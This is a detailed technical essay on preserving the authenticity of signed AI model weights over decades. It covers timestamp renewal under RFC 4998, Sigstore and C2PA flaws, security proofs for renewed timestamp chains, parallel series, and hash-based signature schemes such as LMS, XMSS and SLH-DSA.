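Gondrom and colleagues list the checks from the oldest timestamp to the newest. The reasoning is easier to follow backwards, because each timestamp gives the date at which the verifier should judge the one before it. In 2050 the verifier works through the record for d₁ like this:

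1. The verifier checks the signature on T₃, which must be valid in 2050. From d₁, E₁ and the stored hashes, the verifier computes R and finds the same value in T₃. The file and all the earlier evidence therefore existed in 2041.
2. The verifier judges T₂ as of 2041. Its signature algorithm, its certificate and SHA-256 were all sound then. T₂ contains H(T₁), so T₁ existed in 2033.
3. The verifier judges T₁ as of 2033, two years before the break. The root computed from d₁ matches the one in T₁, so the file existed in 2026. The same checks on the record for model.sig show that it existed in 2026 too.
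4. The verifier judges the signature in model.sig as of 2026. P-256 was sound, the certificate was valid, and the manifest lists the hash of d₁. The company therefore signed this file.

By 2050 attackers can defeat P-256, P-384 and SHA-256. The record still works because each algorithm was secure on the date for which the verifier has to judge it. Cryptographers have studied whether this reasoning can be formally proved.

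If the archive had waited until 2036 to renew T₁, T₂ would show only that T₁ existed in 2036, when an attacker could already have forged both T₁ and the company's signature. The record shows when each renewal took place, but the verifier has to find out from other sources when each algorithm was broken. Schrock likewise says that the chain in his own design cannot prove that the archive renewed in time.

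A secret break is harder to deal with, because the custodian may renew on schedule and still be too late. Gondrom and colleagues anticipated this in 2007 and recommended keeping at least two evidence records for the same data, with different hash functions and different authorities that use different signature algorithms. Two authorities are not enough if both use P-384, since one advance would expose both. This precaution looks like a sensible minimum after the warnings of December 2026, when AI companies had apparently known of a weakness in elliptic curves for weeks before anyone outside heard of it.

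An archive that encrypts its weights also has to decide whether to timestamp the encrypted or the unencrypted files. If it timestamps the encrypted files, the record covers those exact bytes, and the archive can't change to a newer cipher without losing the proof. Gondrom and colleagues also warn that someone may be able to choose a different key or method that decrypts the same bytes into something else, so a timestamp on an encrypted file doesn't always prove what the file contains. Their format has a field for the information needed to encrypt a plain copy again into exactly the same bytes. Building the hash tree from the unencrypted weights is simpler. The timestamp authority receives only the root, so the weights stay secret, although the archive will have to decrypt them for each hash-tree renewal.

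### What exactly does the timestamp cover?

On 3 December 2026 Sigstore published an advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, about a flaw that let a thief keep using a ten-minute certificate after it expired. The timestamps were genuine, but they covered less than verifiers needed.

A timestamp in a Sigstore bundle is a countersignature over the artifact's signature, and the verifier's software checks that the hash in the timestamp matches that signature. The timestamp does not directly cover the model files, the manifest or the certificate. This is usually harmless, because a signature made with a proper key is valid for only one message, so dating the signature also dates the message. But Sigstore accepted a malformed Ed25519 public key, and Chainguard discovered that one fixed signature is valid for every message under that key. A timestamp on that signature did not identify which files had been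 signed, so it was equally valid for files created after the authority issued it.

Chainguard reported the problem on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed their Go, Rust and Python software the same day. Chainguard says that neither the odd key nor the timestamping design was broken on its own, so tools that test one program at a time had missed the problem. That description is fair, but the design left little margin for error. If the token had also covered the manifest, new files would have needed a new timestamp, which would have been dated outside the certificate's ten-minute validity period.

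Given a signature made with ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve scheme, and any other message, an attacker can calculate a proper public key under which the two match. This is harmless today because no certificate connects that key to the signer. But if the certificate authority's algorithm broke, the attacker could forge one. The old signature, with its genuine timestamp, would then seem to cover a manifest of altered files. The archive in the example avoids both problems by putting the whole of model.sig in the tree, since that file contains the manifest and the certificate as well as the signature.

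Other systems have had similar gaps. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Sigstore/Verify package* (2026) records a flaw in Sigstore's JavaScript library. The library could take the signing time from a field that the log's proof did not cover, so whoever supplied the bundle could choose the date. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) produced a photograph that showed winning lottery numbers with a genuine timestamp from before the draw. This was possible because C2PA, a format for authenticating images, allows parts of a file to be left out of the signature calculation.

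### ETSI's formats keep the evidence inside the signature

An evidence record is usually a separate file. The European standards body ETSI instead stores the evidence in the signature itself. It has defined formats for XML documents (XAdES), PDFs (PAdES), JSON data (JAdES) and the older binary format CMS (CAdES), each with four levels of protection. Miyachi (2026), in *Long-Term Validation for JSON Web Signature (LTV-JWS)*, proposes a simpler format for JSON signatures along the lines of XAdES. Its levels show how the evidence builds up:

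- **Base:** the signer signs the data together with a hash of the signer's own certificate. This prevents the substitution of another key described above.
- **Timestamp:** an authority stamps the signature.
- **Long-term validation:** the custodian adds the certificates needed to check the signature, along with proof that nobody had revoked them.
- **Archive:** an authority stamps everything collected so far.

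To renew the evidence, the custodian adds the certificates for the latest archive timestamp, then gets another archive timestamp that covers everything, including those certificates. The original signature never changes. If some certificates are missing, the verifier's result is "indeterminate" rather than "invalid". This distinction is useful for an archive, where missing records are more common than forgeries.

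A signature in Miyachi's format can also cover a list of outside files and their hashes, which is much the same as a model's manifest.

Embedded evidence is convenient when files change hands, because nobody can forget to send it. It takes more work to maintain in a large archive, because every signature needs its own new timestamp at every renewal. A million signatures need a million tokens, whereas evidence records for all of them can share one. In XAdES, each archive timestamp also covers the signed data again, so the custodian has to read the files every time. This is easy with contracts, but model weights are much larger, and the main advantage of timestamp renewal is normally that it avoids rereading them.

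The approaches share an origin, since Gondrom and colleagues describe their standard as a broader version of an archive timestamp that the IETF had earlier defined for use inside signatures. They also explain how to store an evidence record in a CMS signature, as an attribute that the signature does not cover. An archive could therefore renew a million signatures with one timestamp and still attach each file's share of the evidence when it sends the file.

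### The 2026 drafts

RFC 4998 is nearly twenty years old. In 2026, two authors proposed new kinds of evidence record for the move to post-quantum cryptography. Both proposals, like Miyachi's, are individual Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit such a draft, the IETF does not endorse it, and it expires after six months unless the author updates it. The IETF's status page for Schrock's draft lists no stream for publishing it as an RFC.

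Schrock's draft describes how to preserve receipts showing that a named person authorised a high-risk action by a software agent. Regulations may require companies to keep such records for five or six years. The draft stores a chain of timestamps in JSON, labels each hash with its algorithm and requires the dates to increase along the chain. If the evidence depends on a transparency log, independent witnesses can optionally countersign the state of the log, which makes it harder for the log's operator to show different versions to different people.

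*Post-Quantum Evidence Records with Algorithm Agility (Wathīqa Profile)* (Alhemeiri, 2026) describes a scheme in which the custodian signs the data's hash again at each renewal with a different algorithm, such as the post-quantum schemes ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Each new signature also covers a hash of the previous link in the chain. A receipt from a transparency log shows that the signature existed by a certain date.

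RFC 4998 lists a weakening signature algorithm as a reason to renew a timestamp, and the new timestamp can use any algorithm the authority offers. An archive can therefore move to post-quantum signatures under RFC 4998 as soon as it finds a timestamp authority that offers them. Alhemeiri understates this when he describes the standard as chiefly a defence against weakening hash functions and presents the change of signature algorithm as a departure from it.

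Alhemeiri's more original addition is evidence of the earliest date the signature could have been made, which an ordinary timestamp cannot give. The signer includes a number from a randomness beacon, a NIST service that regularly publishes random values. Nobody could have known the number before NIST published it, so the signature must have been made after that. The log receipt gives the latest possible date.

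The beacon signs its values with RSA, and a quantum computer could forge those signatures. Each value also includes a hash of the previous one, so Alhemeiri recommends that verifiers keep their own copy of the series to use after RSA is broken. He also reports that on 5 September 2026 his software received beacon values whose signatures didn't match either the new certificate or the old key. Anyone who stored those values without checking the signatures would have had a defective record from the start.

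Neither draft has an equivalent of hash-tree renewal. In Schrock's format, a renewal can use SHA-384 where the first timestamp used SHA-256, but the new hash covers only the previous timestamp, so the data still depends on the original SHA-256 value. Alhemeiri's draft identifies the data by SHA3-256 throughout. If the original hash function broke in either draft, an attacker could substitute other data, and every later link would still pass verification. This hardly matters for a receipt that a company must keep for six years, but the 2007 standard is the better choice for weights that someone hopes to verify in a century. It has also had far more scrutiny, while Alhemeiri says his security argument has had no independent cryptographic review.

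### Renewing a model signature

In the model-signing format, the bundle (the outer layer of model.sig) has no place for renewals. It has a list for RFC 3161 timestamps, and according to comments in Sigstore's definition, other formats may follow. A custodian could add a second timestamp to the list in 2033, but software would check it against the signature, not the 2026 timestamp.

A second timestamp on the signature may be enough if the publisher used a certificate that lasts for years. It shows that the signature existed in 2033, before the break, which is often all the verifier needs. A second timestamp doesn't help with Sigstore's throwaway keys, because only the original timestamp shows that the signer signed within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. Once an attacker can forge the original, the newer timestamp can't prove that the signer signed in time.

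The custodian can instead keep a separate evidence record, since RFC 4998 works with files of any format. The record covers all of model.sig, including its original timestamp, so the ten-minute check remains possible after the authority's algorithm is broken. The verifier needs separate software to check the record, and must then judge model.sig by the standards of 2026 rather than current ones.

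Sigstore's trust file should go into the tree with the model, so that a verifier can show the stored copy dates from before the break.

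## Does a renewed series of timestamps stay secure after its first algorithms are broken?

The record in the 2050 example stayed valid after P-384 and SHA-256 were broken because each timestamp was still secure when the next one covered it. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) gave the first correct version of this argument. Haber and Stornetta had proposed digital timestamping a year earlier, along with a renewal method that turned out to be wrong.

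### The argument and its premises

Bayer and colleagues argue that a signed document stays good evidence if someone timestamps it before anyone can forge the signature. They apply the same reasoning to the timestamp itself and to the timestamp that renews it.

Suppose an archive gets timestamps T₁ to Tₙ on dates t₁ to tₙ, and each one covers the file and all the earlier timestamps. Let bᵢ be the date when somebody first becomes able to forge Tᵢ, whether by breaking an algorithm or by stealing the authority's key. The verifier works backwards, as in the 2050 example. Tₙ must still be unforgeable today, and it shows that the earlier timestamps existed at tₙ. If tₙ came before bₙ₋₁, then Tₙ₋₁ is genuine, and so on back to T₁. The whole chain holds if

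tᵢ₊₁ < bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, and today < bₙ.

No algorithm has to last for a century. Each one only has to last until the next renewal.

The mistake in the 1991 method was to renew the timestamp without the document. *Long-lived digital integrity using short-lived hash functions* (Haber, 2006) explains that an attacker who can find a second document with the same hash as the first can attach it to the old timestamp, and the renewal then protects the substitute just as well. Stamping the document alone is no better, because the new timestamp has no connection to the original date. The custodian has to stamp the document and the old timestamp together. RFC 4998 includes hash-tree renewal for the same reason, since its timestamp renewal, which takes less computation, resembles the 1991 method. The inventors of the 1991 method, Haber and Stornetta, described a more detailed protocol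 in a 1994 patent, but *Renewing cryptographic timestamps* found weaknesses in that protocol too.

The argument depends on four premises:

- The archive made each renewal before anybody could forge the previous timestamp.
- Each authority gave the correct time. A single dishonest authority can carry a forgery across a break. If T₁'s algorithm broke in 2035, the authority could stamp a forged T₁ in 2037 and write 2033, and every honest renewal after that would protect the result.
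- Each renewal covered the files and all the earlier evidence, at least whenever the hash function was in doubt.
- The verifier knows when each algorithm failed. Without those dates, nobody can check the condition tᵢ₊₁ < bᵢ.

Some schemes avoid accumulating old timestamps by having a notary check the old evidence, vouch for it and delete it. A later verifier then cannot check whether the notary did this properly, as Geihs (2018) points out in *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality*, a doctoral thesis that contains the fullest set of proofs on renewal.

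### What the proofs establish

For more than a decade, there was a convincing argument that renewal was secure, but no formal proof. In 2006, Haber and Kamat extended the method to other changes that an archive makes to its contents over time. They described a service that could prove the contents were intact throughout, but they gave no security proof for the design. In the same year, Haber asked whether theorists could express mathematically that the difficulty of an attack is "a moving target".

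Ordinary security proofs assume a limit on the attacker's total computation, and an attacker who keeps working for centuries will exceed any such limit. Canetti, Cheung and colleagues instead limited computation per unit of time in their 2008 paper *Modeling Computational Security in Long-Lived Systems*. They modelled Haber and Kamat's system as a series of signing services, each taking over from the last. If each period is ten years, a service signs for ten years, spends another twenty only checking its old signatures, and then shuts down, so at most three services run at once.

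Canetti and colleagues proved that a renewed series of timestamps can recover from failures. Even if there were forgeries and stolen keys before some date, a service that starts after that date will almost certainly not accept a new forgery over any period that isn't astronomically long. This helps protect files that enter the archive after a failure, but it doesn't help much with older ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular document stays protected indefinitely. An attacker has a tiny chance of guessing a valid certificate in each period, but the chance of succeeding at least once becomes large over enough periods, and an attacker who succeeds once can keep renewing the forgery forever.

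*On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems based on the Evidence Record Syntax* (Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann) extends this proof to the evidence records of RFC 4998 by also accounting for a succession of hash functions. Both proofs assume that computers never get faster, which is implausible over a century.

Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann (2016), in *A Security Analysis of Techniques for Long-Term Integrity Protection*, dropped that assumption. Their attacker's computers speed up over time and can change type, for example from ordinary to quantum. They define security through a game:

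1. The attacker can move the clock forward, never back, and can ask any active authority for timestamps.
2. When an authority's period of validity ends, the attacker can have its private key for nothing. When a hash function's period ends, the attacker can choose its output for any input that nobody has hashed yet.
3. The attacker wins by producing a file, a date and a chain of timestamps that passes verification, although nobody had hashed that file by that date.

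They proved that an attacker who wins this game must have broken some signature or hash function during its period of validity. Breaking an algorithm after that period doesn't help the attacker, as Bayer and colleagues had argued less formally.

The thesis gives a simpler bound for timestamps made with signatures. If εᵢ is the chance that the attacker breaks service i while it is valid, then

chance of a forgery ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

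The sum includes every timestamp service that has ever operated, since the attacker can choose which one to attack. If there have been 65,536 (2¹⁶) services and the attacker's chance of success against each was at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance of a forgery is at most 2⁻¹¹², about one in 5 × 10³³. The 2016 paper's bound is looser, giving 104 bits of security for the same number of services, because it also allows for up to 256 hash values in each chain. Doubling the number of services reduces security by one bit, so if an archive renewed every ten years for a thousand years and each renewal added one new service, the total loss would be less than seven bits.

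### Why collision resistance may not be enough

These proofs simplify how hashing works. In the thesis's theorem about signatures, the authority receives the whole file. In the 2016 paper, it receives a hash computed by a random oracle, an imaginary function that picks each output at random. Geihs and colleagues acknowledge the usual criticism that no real function behaves like that. Real authorities receive only a hash from a real function. People normally require such a function to be collision resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

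A security proof usually works by showing that anyone who could forge evidence could also find a hash collision, which is assumed to be infeasible. Timing makes this argument difficult for renewal. Suppose that in 2041 an attacker submits a hash value R, made with the new function G, for renewal. In 2050, after SHA-256 is broken, the attacker reveals a file that matches both R and a genuine SHA-256 timestamp from 2026, although the file didn't exist in 2026. If the attacker already had that file in 2041, SHA-256 had failed earlier than everyone thought, which is the contradiction the proof needs. But the attacker showed nobody the file until 2050, when anyone can break SHA-256, so producing it then contradicts nothing. G's collision resistance prevents the attacker from matching R to two different files, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacker had any file when submitting R.

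Geihs explains this difficulty for commitments, which work like sealed digital envelopes, and concludes that a proof from the ordinary property seems impossible, at least with standard techniques. He describes a gap in the proof but no attack on any hash function in use.

*Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions* (Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann, 2017) closed the gap by requiring a different property, preimage awareness. A hash function is preimage-aware if anyone who outputs a hash value and later produces a matching input must have known that input from the start. Formally, an efficient program called the extractor must be able to work out the input from the hash value and a log of the attacker's calls to the function's inner workings. In the proof, running the extractor in 2041 recovers the file from R, which shows that the attacker had broken SHA-256 while it was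 still supposed to be secure. This proof also relies on an idealised component inside the hash function, though a smaller one than a random oracle.

Buldas and Laur (2006) showed that secure timestamping doesn't strictly need collision resistance, so a published collision doesn't by itself make existing timestamps worthless. A custodian should still renew them as soon as a collision is published.

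The price of the new proof is a weaker bound. Buldas and colleagues found that the security level "degrades cubic over time". In the thesis's version, for timestamps that consist of a published root hash, the chance of a forgery after t years is at most

12 · t³ · (N · R)² · L · δ,

where N is the number of documents under each root, R the number of roots published per year, L the number of new timestamp schemes per year and δ the basic chance of breaking a hash function. The number of schemes grows with t. So does the number of published roots, which enters the bound squared, and together they produce the cube. With four billion documents per root, 365 roots and ten new schemes a year, and δ = 2⁻¹⁹², the results are:

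| Time | Upper limit on the chance of a forgery |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2⁻¹⁰⁴ |
| 10 years | 2⁻⁹⁴ |
| 100 years | 2⁻⁸⁴ |
| 1,000 years (same formula) | 2⁻⁷⁴ |

Even the last figure is about one in 10²². The bound is much more sensitive to the strength of the hash function than to time. With δ = 2⁻¹²⁸, the same formula gives about one in a million after a century. These are upper limits, and the real chance may be far lower, but they are a reason to choose hash functions with a generous security margin. Smaller trees also lower the limit. With 65,536 documents per root, the limit after a century falls from 2⁻⁸⁴ to 2⁻¹¹⁶.

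Later work has mostly applied these ideas. *ELSA* (2018), a design for storing large datasets, renews timestamps using commitments with a property similar to preimage awareness. In a simulation reported in the thesis, it protected 12,000 small files over a hundred years. *Analysis of Client-Side Security for Long-Term Time-Stamping Service* (2021) examines the hash that the requester computes before contacting the authority. It finds the ANSI and ISO/IEC standards ambiguous about how to renew that hash, proposes a scheme that renews both the requester's side and the authority's, and analyses the scheme's security. It also states that earlier proofs covered only the authority's side, which is a little unfair to the 2016 paper, where the requester does hash everything again, though only with a random oracle. *A Blockchain-based Long-term Time-Stamping Scheme* (Meng and Chen, 2022) notes that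 blockchain timestamps also depend on algorithms with limited lifespans.

### A break that nobody announces

All of these bounds assume that custodians replace algorithms in time. Geihs and colleagues state that an algorithm's security must not "break unexpectedly" while the algorithm is valid. In the thesis, if someone breaks an algorithm early, the authority's certificate must be revoked, which is possible only if someone other than the attacker knows about the break.

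Haber called this premise "arguably questionable" but defended it. He wrote that attacks on hash functions usually advance in steps, so a system's operators can switch well before the old function collapses. For example, researchers published a serious theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and the first public collision came in 2017. However, published attacks are a biased sample because they exclude attacks that stay secret. The weakness in elliptic curves reported in December 2026 had apparently been secret for weeks.

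Consider the archive from the earlier example again. It timestamped a model in 2026 with P-384, renewed with a post-quantum signature in 2033, and was in good time for the public break of elliptic curves in 2035. Now suppose that an attacker had secretly broken the curves in 2030:

1. In 2030 the attacker computes the private keys of the company that signed the model and of the authority that timestamped it.
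2. The attacker alters the weights, writes a new manifest and signs it with the company's key.
3. The attacker builds a hash tree over the altered files and signs a timestamp for its root, dated 2026, with the authority's key.
4. In 2032 the attacker sends a hash of this forged timestamp to an honest authority that uses post-quantum signatures. The authority sees only a hash and stamps it with the correct date.
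5. In 2035 other people discover the same break and publish it.

A verifier in 2050 finds two records, one for the original weights and one forged for altered weights. Each contains a timestamp dated 2026 that was renewed before 2035, so both pass every check, and the forged record has the earlier renewal. The attacker didn't need access to the archive and can present the altered weights as another institution's copy. The honest authority could not have prevented this by checking the old timestamp before renewing it, because the forged timestamp would have passed.

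An attacker can exploit the period between the date P-384 is actually broken and the date verifiers believe it was broken. Renewing more often with P-384 does not shorten this period. Someone who has broken P-384 can forge a series of annual timestamps from 2026 to 2030 as easily as a single timestamp.

If historians later established that the break happened in 2030, the verifier would have to reject both the genuine record and the forgery, because neither had a timestamp independent of elliptic curves until after 2030. If the archive had obtained a post-quantum timestamp in 2029, its record would pass under the corrected date and the forgery would still fail. A custodian therefore benefits more from adding a second kind of timestamp early than from frequently renewing the first kind.

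### Running two series in parallel

The obvious way to get that second kind of timestamp early is to start two series on the first day, as RFC 4998 recommends. The first might use elliptic-curve signatures and SHA-256. The second might come from a different authority and use a hash-based signature and SHA3-256, which has a quite different internal design from SHA-256. The attacker in the example can forge the first series back to 2026, but can't get a timestamp in the second series from before 2030, when the altered weights first existed. The genuine model has timestamps from 2026 in both series, so a verifier who sees both models' records can tell which model is genuine.

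A verifier who sees only the forgery may not know that a second series should exist, so the attacker can leave it out and claim that the archive never had one. The archive therefore has to publish its practice of keeping a second series somewhere that will survive, such as in a policy that other institutions also hold.

Verifiers also need a rule for combining several series. If they require every series to pass, a forger has to defeat all of them, but one missed renewal makes the genuine weights unverifiable. If they accept any series that passes, the weights stay verifiable after a lapse in one series, but a forger needs to defeat only the weakest. A sensible compromise is to treat a missing or expired series as missing evidence and a contradiction between series as a warning. If there are only two series and nobody knows of a break, the verifier can't tell which is wrong. With three, the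 one that disagrees with the other two is probably wrong.

Surety, which has sold timestamps based on the method of Bayer and colleagues since 1995, originally hashed every document with both MD5 and SHA-1, so a forger would have needed two documents that matched under both. In 2004 and 2005, researchers published attacks on each function. Haber reports that Surety moved to SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160 in 2005 and offered to renew its customers' old records. Using two functions had kept the timestamps secure, since SHA-1 still held in practice when MD5 was broken. But both functions were derived from MD4, and the same research group developed the attacks on both. For parallel series, "unrelated" should mean that no single idea is likely to break both algorithms.

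Keeping two series also lets the custodian replace one that fails. Suppose the first series lapses in 2060 because of a missed renewal, while the second is intact. The custodian can start a replacement that covers the files and all the evidence from the second series. If the second series fails in 2090, the replacement still proves that the second series' evidence existed in 2060, when it was sound, so the files can still be traced back to 2026. This works only if somebody notices the lapse while another series is intact.

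### The odds over a century and a millennium

A limit of one in 10²⁵ on the chance of forgery covers only attacks on sound algorithms, so it doesn't measure how likely an archive's evidence is to fail. In practice, evidence is much more likely to fail because one of the premises behind that limit is false: the archive renews too late, an authority loses its key, the software skips a file, or somebody has secretly broken an algorithm.

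Let p be the chance that something of this kind ruins a series between one renewal and the next. If the chance is the same each time and the failures are independent, the series survives n renewals with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With k independent series, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵏ. For a renewal every ten years, this gives:

| Chance of failure per renewal | One series, 100 years | One series, 1,000 years | Three series, 100 years | Three series, 1,000 years |
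|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 94% | 2% |

Nobody has measured p, and 1% is only an illustration. A 1% failure rate would be excellent for an institution that has to do a technical job correctly once a decade, usually with new staff each time. Renewing every year with the same 1% risk per renewal would lower the chance of lasting a century from 90% to 37%, because there would be ten times as many chances for a mistake. But p would probably be smaller for annual renewals, since staff would get more practice and algorithms would have less time to weaken between renewals.

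The figures for three series assume that the verifier can tell which one survived. That is reasonable for a missed renewal, which leaves a visible gap, but not for a secret break. If the verifier couldn't detect failures and went with the majority, at least two of the three series would have to be intact. At p = 1%, the chance of this is 97% after a century, compared with 90% for a single series. After a millennium it is 30%, compared with 37% for a single series, because by then each series is more likely to have failed than survived.

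Repairs greatly improve the odds. If the custodian notices each failure and replaces the failed series within the decade, the evidence is lost only when all three series fail in the same decade. If p = 1% and failures are independent, the chance of that is one in a million per decade, and the evidence has a 99.99% chance of surviving a millennium.

Independence is the weak part of this calculation. Suppose each series still has a 1% chance of failing per decade, but some of those failures have a cause that destroys all three at once:

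| Share of failures that hit all three series | Survival over 1,000 years, no repairs | Survival over 1,000 years, with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99.99% |
| One in ten | 71% | 90% |
| Half | 57% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

With repairs, almost all the remaining risk comes from shared causes, and a fourth or fifth series would hardly reduce it.

Some shared causes of failure are mathematical. Shor's algorithm threatens both RSA and elliptic curves, so a series based on each would fail in the same few years. Schemes with no mathematics in common may also fail together, because an AI system that becomes good enough to break one can immediately be set to work on the next. Other shared causes come from software and institutions. Three series that use the same software library will have the same bugs. Three series kept by one archive will all lapse if it loses its funding, whichever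 algorithms they use. To avoid this, separate institutions would have to run the series, each with its own copy of the weights, because hash-tree renewal requires reading them again.

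## Which signature schemes are most likely to last?

A publisher needs a signature scheme for the original signature, and an archive that runs several unrelated series of timestamps needs one for each series. Most schemes assume that the hash function used to shorten the data before signing is secure, and that a separate mathematical problem protecting the private key is hard to solve. RSA relies on factoring, ECDSA on discrete logarithms, and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, on lattice problems. If either assumption fails, attackers can forge signatures.

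Hash-based signatures depend only on a hash function, which also protects the private key. An archive already relies on a hash function to recognise its files, so these signatures add no new mathematical assumption. This makes them the best candidates for long-term use. However, they are larger and slower to create than other signatures, and some versions use a private key that is dangerous to back up.

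### Signing a single message

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport invented the simplest hash-based scheme in the 1970s. It relies on the fact that hashing is easy to do and infeasible to reverse: given a hash, nobody should be able to find an input that produces it (a preimage). The scheme works like this:

1. The signer generates 256 pairs of random 32-byte values. These 512 values are the private key.
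2. The signer hashes each value and publishes the 512 hashes as the public key.
3. To sign a message, the signer hashes it with SHA-256, which gives 256 bits. For each bit, the signer reveals one value from the matching pair: the left value for a 0, the right value for a 1.
4. The verifier hashes the message, then hashes each revealed value and compares it with the published hash.

To sign a different message, a forger needs at least one value the signer never revealed, and would have to find a preimage to get it. The signature takes 8,192 bytes and the public key 16,384.

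The key is safe for only one message. If the signer uses it again, both values become public in about half the pairs, those where the two hashes differ. A forger can then choose those 128 or so bits freely and has to match only the rest. Each further signature halves the number of bits left to match. After five signatures, about 16 remain, and a forger can find a suitable message by trying about 65,000 variants.

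### Winternitz chains

Modern schemes save space with a method by Robert Winternitz, in which one secret value signs several bits. The signer takes a secret x, hashes it 15 times in a row, and publishes the result, H¹⁵(x). To sign a hexadecimal digit N, from 0 to 15, the signer reveals H^N(x). The verifier hashes that value another 15 − N times and checks that the result matches the public value. For the digit 6, the signer reveals H⁶(x) and the verifier hashes it nine more times.

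Anyone can move forward along the chain, so someone who has seen H⁶(x) can compute H⁷(x) and sign the digit 7. To prevent this, the signer adds up 15 − N for every digit N and signs this checksum too. Raising any digit of the message lowers the checksum, so a forger would have to move backwards on at least one of the checksum's chains, which would require finding a preimage.

NIST's *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* gives an example with a 32-bit hash, 63F1E90B. Its eight hexadecimal digits fall short of 15 by 9, 12, 0, 14, 1, 6, 15 and 4, which add up to a checksum of 61, or 3D in hexadecimal. The signer therefore signs ten digits, each with its own chain, by revealing H⁶(x₀), H³(x₁), H¹⁵(x₂) and so on, ending with H³(x₈) and H¹³(x₉) for the checksum.

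A full 256-bit hash has 64 digits and its checksum has three, so the signature contains 67 values, or 2,144 bytes. This is about a quarter the size of a Lamport signature. Chains of 255 steps would cut the number of values to 34 but require far more hashing.

Now suppose the signer in the example uses the same key for a second message, whose hash is 2C583A74:

| | Message digits | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
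| First message | 6 3 F 1 E 9 0 B | 3 D |
| Second message | 2 C 5 8 3 A 7 4 | 4 5 |
| Lower digit in each column | 2 3 5 1 3 9 0 4 | 3 5 |
| A forgery | 5 7 9 6 8 9 4 D | 3 B |

In each column, the attacker takes the value from whichever signature has the lower digit and hashes it forward as far as necessary. This lets the attacker forge a signature for any hash whose digits, including the checksum, are all at least as high as those in the third row. After one signature, the only such hash is the one the signer already signed. After two, roughly 3% of possible hashes qualify, so an attacker would need to try about 30 slightly different versions of the altered file to find one. The share is far smaller with 256-bit hashes, but NIST warns that two signatures from one key still make it feasible to forge signatures on arbitrary messages.

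### Merkle's tree and the danger of backups

A key that can sign only once isn't much use to a publisher. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle found a way to combine many one-time keys in a hash tree, the same kind that archives use for timestamps, so that the root serves as a single short, long-term public key for all of them. To sign with k₂, the third key in a tree of eight, the signer sends the one-time signature and the three hashes that connect k₂ to the root: h₃, h₀₁ and h₄₋₇. A tree with 20 levels holds about a million keys and adds only 640 bytes to each signature.

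LMS (Leighton-Micali Signatures) and XMSS (the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme) both work this way, and NIST approved them in October 2020. They add a different prefix to the input of almost every hash computation, so an attacker can't search for a match to many keys at once. XMSS also scrambles each input with a mask. Both schemes can stack trees, with the keys in an upper tree signing the roots of the trees below.

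The signer has to remember which one-time keys it has used, normally with a counter. Cryptographers call these schemes "stateful" for this reason, and the counter makes ordinary backups dangerous:

1. On Monday an administrator backs up the private key. The counter is at 500.
2. By Friday the company has signed 20 files, using keys 500 to 519.
3. The server fails, and the administrator restores Monday's backup.
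4. The company signs another file, and the software uses key 500 again.

Both signatures from key 500 are valid, so nobody notices the mistake. But an attacker who has both can forge a third that verifies against the company's genuine public key. In *Hash-based Signatures*, a draft of IETF guidance, Wiggers (2026) warns that copying a virtual machine can also cause a key to be used twice. Signatures with a timestamp from before the mistake remain good evidence, as they do after any other break.

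NIST therefore requires signers to keep these keys in hardware that can't export them, even in encrypted form. That prevents the accident above, but the key is lost if the hardware fails. A company can prepare for this by publishing public keys from several devices at the start and keeping the spares in storage. It can also use one device to sign the roots of separate trees on several others, so that the company can still sign if it loses one of those. After objections to the export ban, NIST is working on a revision that would allow export with safeguards, according to NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS*.

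Wiggers points out that stateful keys may have to last 10 to 20 years or more. Over that time, storage media decay and new staff have to learn procedures they will rarely use. Losing the key would only stop a publisher from signing new models, but reusing part of it casts doubt on models already signed with it.

Outsiders can sometimes detect reuse of a one-time key. Each signature contains its key's number, so anyone with all of a publisher's signatures can look for duplicates. Wiggers suggests that a public log could serve this purpose. The log wouldn't reveal signatures that the publisher never added to it.

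One-time keys would suit Sigstore well, since its signers already throw each key away after signing. They would have no counter to track and nothing to back up. But NIST hasn't approved one-time signatures on their own, and the smallest LMS tree it allows holds 32 keys.

### SLH-DSA, which needs no counter

NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) defines SLH-DSA, which began as a competition entry called SPHINCS+. SLH-DSA replaces the counter with an enormous number of keys, and the signer picks one more or less at random. The keys that sign messages can also be used a few times without becoming insecure.

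The version with the smallest signatures, SLH-DSA-128s, has 2⁶³ of these keys. The signer never stores them, because the software can recompute any of them from a short secret seed. Signing takes three steps:

1. The signer hashes the message together with a fresh value. Part of the result selects one of the 2⁶³ keys, and the signer uses that key to sign the rest.
2. The selected key, called a FORS key (for "forest of random subsets"), consists of 14 small trees with 4,096 secret values each. The rest of the hash gives 14 numbers between 0 and 4,095. The signer reveals the value at that position in each tree, with the 12 hashes that connect it to the tree's root.
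3. A Winternitz key signs the FORS public key. That Winternitz key belongs to a tree of 512, and a key in the layer above signs the tree's root. This continues through seven layers, and the root of the top tree is in the public key.

If the signer picks the same FORS key twice, the second signature reveals at most 14 more of its 57,344 secret values. To exploit this, a forger would need a message that selects the same key and, in all 14 trees, one of the two revealed values. Even if the message selects the same key, the chance of matching the values is (2/4096)¹⁴, or 2⁻¹⁵⁴. The Winternitz keys higher up sign repeatedly, but each always signs the same root because the signer recomputes the same trees from the same seed. The repeated signatures are therefore identical and reveal nothing new.

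A publisher can therefore copy an SLH-DSA key to as many backups as it likes. The design allows up to 2⁶⁴ signatures per key, and NIST calculates that a signer producing ten billion a second would take more than 58 years to reach that limit.

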